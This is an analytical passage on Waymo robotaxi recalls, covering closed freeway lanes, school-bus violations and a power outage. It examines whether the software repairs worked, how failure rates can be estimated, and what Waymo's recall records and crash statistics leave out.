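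The traffic break on Interstate 280, where a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic, is harder to classify. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan explains that anyone who drives Californian freeways long enough will experience one, though he had never heard of them before moving to the state. Waymo says its fleet makes half a million trips a week, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*. If one trip in 100,000 included a traffic break, the fleet would encounter five a week. A company of that size can collect examples of situations that most drivers see once in several years.

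In December 2025, a fire caused a power cut in San Francisco, an event that even a fleet rarely encounters. Waymos stalled at traffic lights that had gone dark. According to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, Waymo shut down its service, at least 63 cars had to be retrieved manually, and one emergency vehicle was stuck for 40 minutes.

Every Waymo runs nearly the same policy, so many cars can make the same mistake at once, whereas human drivers would have reacted to the dark traffic lights in different ways. Sixty-three cars stalling on the same day can block a city's streets, while stalls spread over 63 days would mostly be a nuisance to the people behind them. The freeway incidents were also grouped, with 13 on three dates. The cars in each group probably faced similar conditions, so these incidents provide much less information about the failure rate than 13 on separate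 dates would.

None of these cases is contrived. The trouble came from weather, road crews, school buses and police officers doing their jobs.

### Could someone have listed these situations beforehand?

Anyone who has studied for a driving test could have listed floods, roadworks, school buses and police hand signals as situations a driver might meet. Xu and colleagues already included a category for construction zones in their 2025 search of Waymo's logs.

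TechYes recounts that in June 2024, a Phoenix police officer stopped a Waymo that had driven in the oncoming lanes of a construction zone, apparently because it had misinterpreted the signs. The Machine Herald (2026) describes a Waymo that got stuck during a grass fire beside Interstate 280 in August 2025. The Highway Patrol was directing drivers to reverse along the freeway, which the car couldn't do, and an officer spent about half an hour moving it by hand.

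A tester's list that included roadworks would also include level crossings, funeral processions and loose horses, none of which appears in these recalls. If five of the 50 situations on a list lead to recalls, the list is useful, but testing the other 45 also takes time.

The entries are also too broad to be good failure regions. Waymo's cars probably drive past most roadworks without trouble, so "roadworks" may have a low failure rate. "An officer signals stop and then disappears behind a passing lorry" probably has a much higher rate, but few people would think of it before it caused a crash. Testers could find such cases by combining each situation with standard complications, such as a blocked view, darkness or a second hazard. Fifty situations and 20 complications make 1,000 combinations, which a simulator can run overnight.

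Closed freeway lanes are a better test of prediction. After Waymo filed its recall report in June 2026, anyone who read about the incidents in Phoenix and the Bay Area could have predicted more failures of the same kind. That autumn, at least 11 more cars entered closed freeway lanes.

### Did the June repair fail?

After the Phoenix incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. The seven Bay Area incidents followed on 18 May, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

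The June software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and let its remote staff help a car that had entered one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

Eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo made a change on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", and that three days later three cars drove into lanes closed with cones. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips in other states too.

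Accounts differ on whether this was the old failure or a new one. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* quotes a DMV spokesman who called the events of 18 May "similar incidents". Waymo filed a separate recall with a different description and attributed the closed-lane events to unusual circumstances. The new recall also covers cars with the sixth generation of Waymo's driving system, while the June recall covered only the fifth.

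The DMV's description seems more accurate. In both May and November, cars entered freeway lanes that crews had closed with cones, so a test case written in June as "freeway lane closed by cones" would have covered both. The causes also overlap. Wilkins quotes improper recognition of closed lanes as the November defect, and failure to recognise the construction zone was one of the two causes Waymo gave in June. The software fault may have been different in November, but road workers behind the cones faced the same danger.

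The June repair may still have helped. There were 13 known incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The counts are similar, but freeway driving was restricted for part of the spring, and Waymo may have driven many more freeway miles in the autumn. The accounts of the November filing include no incidents between late June and the end of September. Either the repair worked fairly well for three months, or the filing covers only incidents from October onward.

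Part of the repair may have been too narrow. The June software improved how the car responds to emergency vehicles, but only when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. If the car detected no roadworks at the traffic break on 6 November, the improvement wouldn't have applied to the police cars there.

Similarly, training KataGo on some rings of stones left it vulnerable to others. Developers who fix each reported failure need to test the fix on cases they didn't use to design it. For closed lanes, that means closures in other cities, with other layouts of cones and signs. By the 3/n rule, to be 95% confident that the car enters fewer than one in 1,000 closed lanes, they have to test about 3,000 closures with no incursions.

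Waymo vehicles also continued to fail around school buses after a software update meant to fix the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025. In one of the later incidents, in Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo passed a bus that was picking up pupils, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators at the NTSB.

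Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after the software update, but the monthly rate could still have fallen, because the period after the update was much longer. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the two months before the update and 21 in the roughly nine months of school since, most would have come after it even though the monthly rate fell by more than three quarters. Outsiders can't calculate the actual change because, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, the total is hidden. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

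Even if incidents fell sharply, the repair would be incomplete. Some of the remaining incidents may have had a cause that changing the car's priorities would not have removed. Head Topics reports that in one January case, the car stopped for a school bus and drove on only after a remote worker wrongly confirmed that there were no children.

Waymo's other remedy is to keep the cars away from the situation, as it now does with freeways and places that may flood. In the formula for failure shares, this lowers P(A) and leaves f(A) unchanged. It works immediately and doesn't require anyone to understand the fault, but it depends on knowing where the situation will arise, which is easier for planned roadworks than for debris or a burst pipe. The change of 6 November reduced exposure but didn't end it, as three cars entered closed lanes afterwards.

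### Miles, trips and crash rates

Waymo's cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, according to a company figure reported by TNW. At half a million trips a week, they made roughly 2.7 million trips between 11 April and 18 May. There were 13 freeway incidents in that period, or about one per 200,000 trips.

That figure gives a sense of scale, but it is not the failure rate in construction zones, since many trips use no freeway and most freeway trips probably pass no closure. Estimating f(A) would also require the number of times the cars approached a closed lane and stayed out of it, which Waymo's June filing doesn't include.

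Waymo also compares its crashes with those of human drivers. The following claims all concern crashes that cause serious injury, and all come from Waymo:

| Reported in | Waymo's claim | How many times fewer than human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 91% fewer | 11 |
| June 2026 | 13 times fewer | 13 |
| September 2026 | 95% fewer | 20 |

The first comes from BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, the second from TNW and the third from Rivers. If the comparison is fair, this is an excellent record. Repetition by journalists doesn't make the figures independent. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) independently analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, but it doesn't compare that rate with the rate for human drivers.

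The newspaper also reports that Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars. Both findings can be true, because a fleet that drives four times as far has three times as many crashes if its crash rate falls by a quarter.

The recalls don't contradict Waymo's claim about serious injuries, because the failures behind them caused very few injuries. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus behaviour or the 11 closed-lane incidents, and the car in the flood was empty. A car that wrongly drives past a school bus affects the serious-injury record only if someone is seriously hurt.

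Luck may partly explain why none of the 11 incursions into construction zones led to a collision. With so few incursions, the chance of a collision in each one could still be as high as 24% at 95% confidence. That figure assumes the incursions were independent, which those on the same night probably weren't. The lack of injuries so far is therefore weak evidence that driving into a construction zone is safe for the people working there.

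An overall crash rate can also hide a type of situation where the policy does worse than people. Judging whether Waymo's cars are worse than people at closed lanes would require knowing how often human drivers enter them. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally before it decided on the school bus recall, but the filing doesn't give the figures.

### What the records leave out

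Waymo writes its own recall reports, which cover only failures that somebody noticed. Its monitoring found the first known school-bus event, which had led to no citation. The Austin school district documented 19 violations and dated at least five of them after Waymo's repair. A school district has good reason to watch for cars that pass its buses, but nobody has a similar reason to report a robotaxi that hesitates too long at a roundabout. Mistakes of that kind could be much more common and never lead to a recall.

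Investigators also examine some accidents that involve no clear failure. In January 2026, a Waymo travelling at about 17 mph struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica after she got out of a stopped car. She had minor injuries. A careful human driver might have hit her too, or might have been driving more slowly outside a school at drop-off time. Federal investigators are still examining the accident.

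The records are also imperfect evidence about learned policies, because Waymo's driving system combines trained networks with parts that engineers designed. In the school-bus case, the filing doesn't specify whether the new prediction method was a trained network or whether the feature for priority vehicles was a hand-written rule. The failure came from how the two worked together, so testing either one alone might not have revealed it.

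The filings also do not describe the training data, so calling the freeway incidents "shifted" is only a guess. Waymo's engineers could settle the question by counting construction zones in their data, as Xu and colleagues did with the company's logs.

The records cover only the places and conditions in which Waymo lets its cars drive. Freeway failures could hardly appear before freeway service began, and they will mostly disappear while the service is suspended. If the cars spent a year on dry city streets, the absence of recalls for floods or closed lanes would be good news for passengers but little evidence of how the policy handles those conditions.
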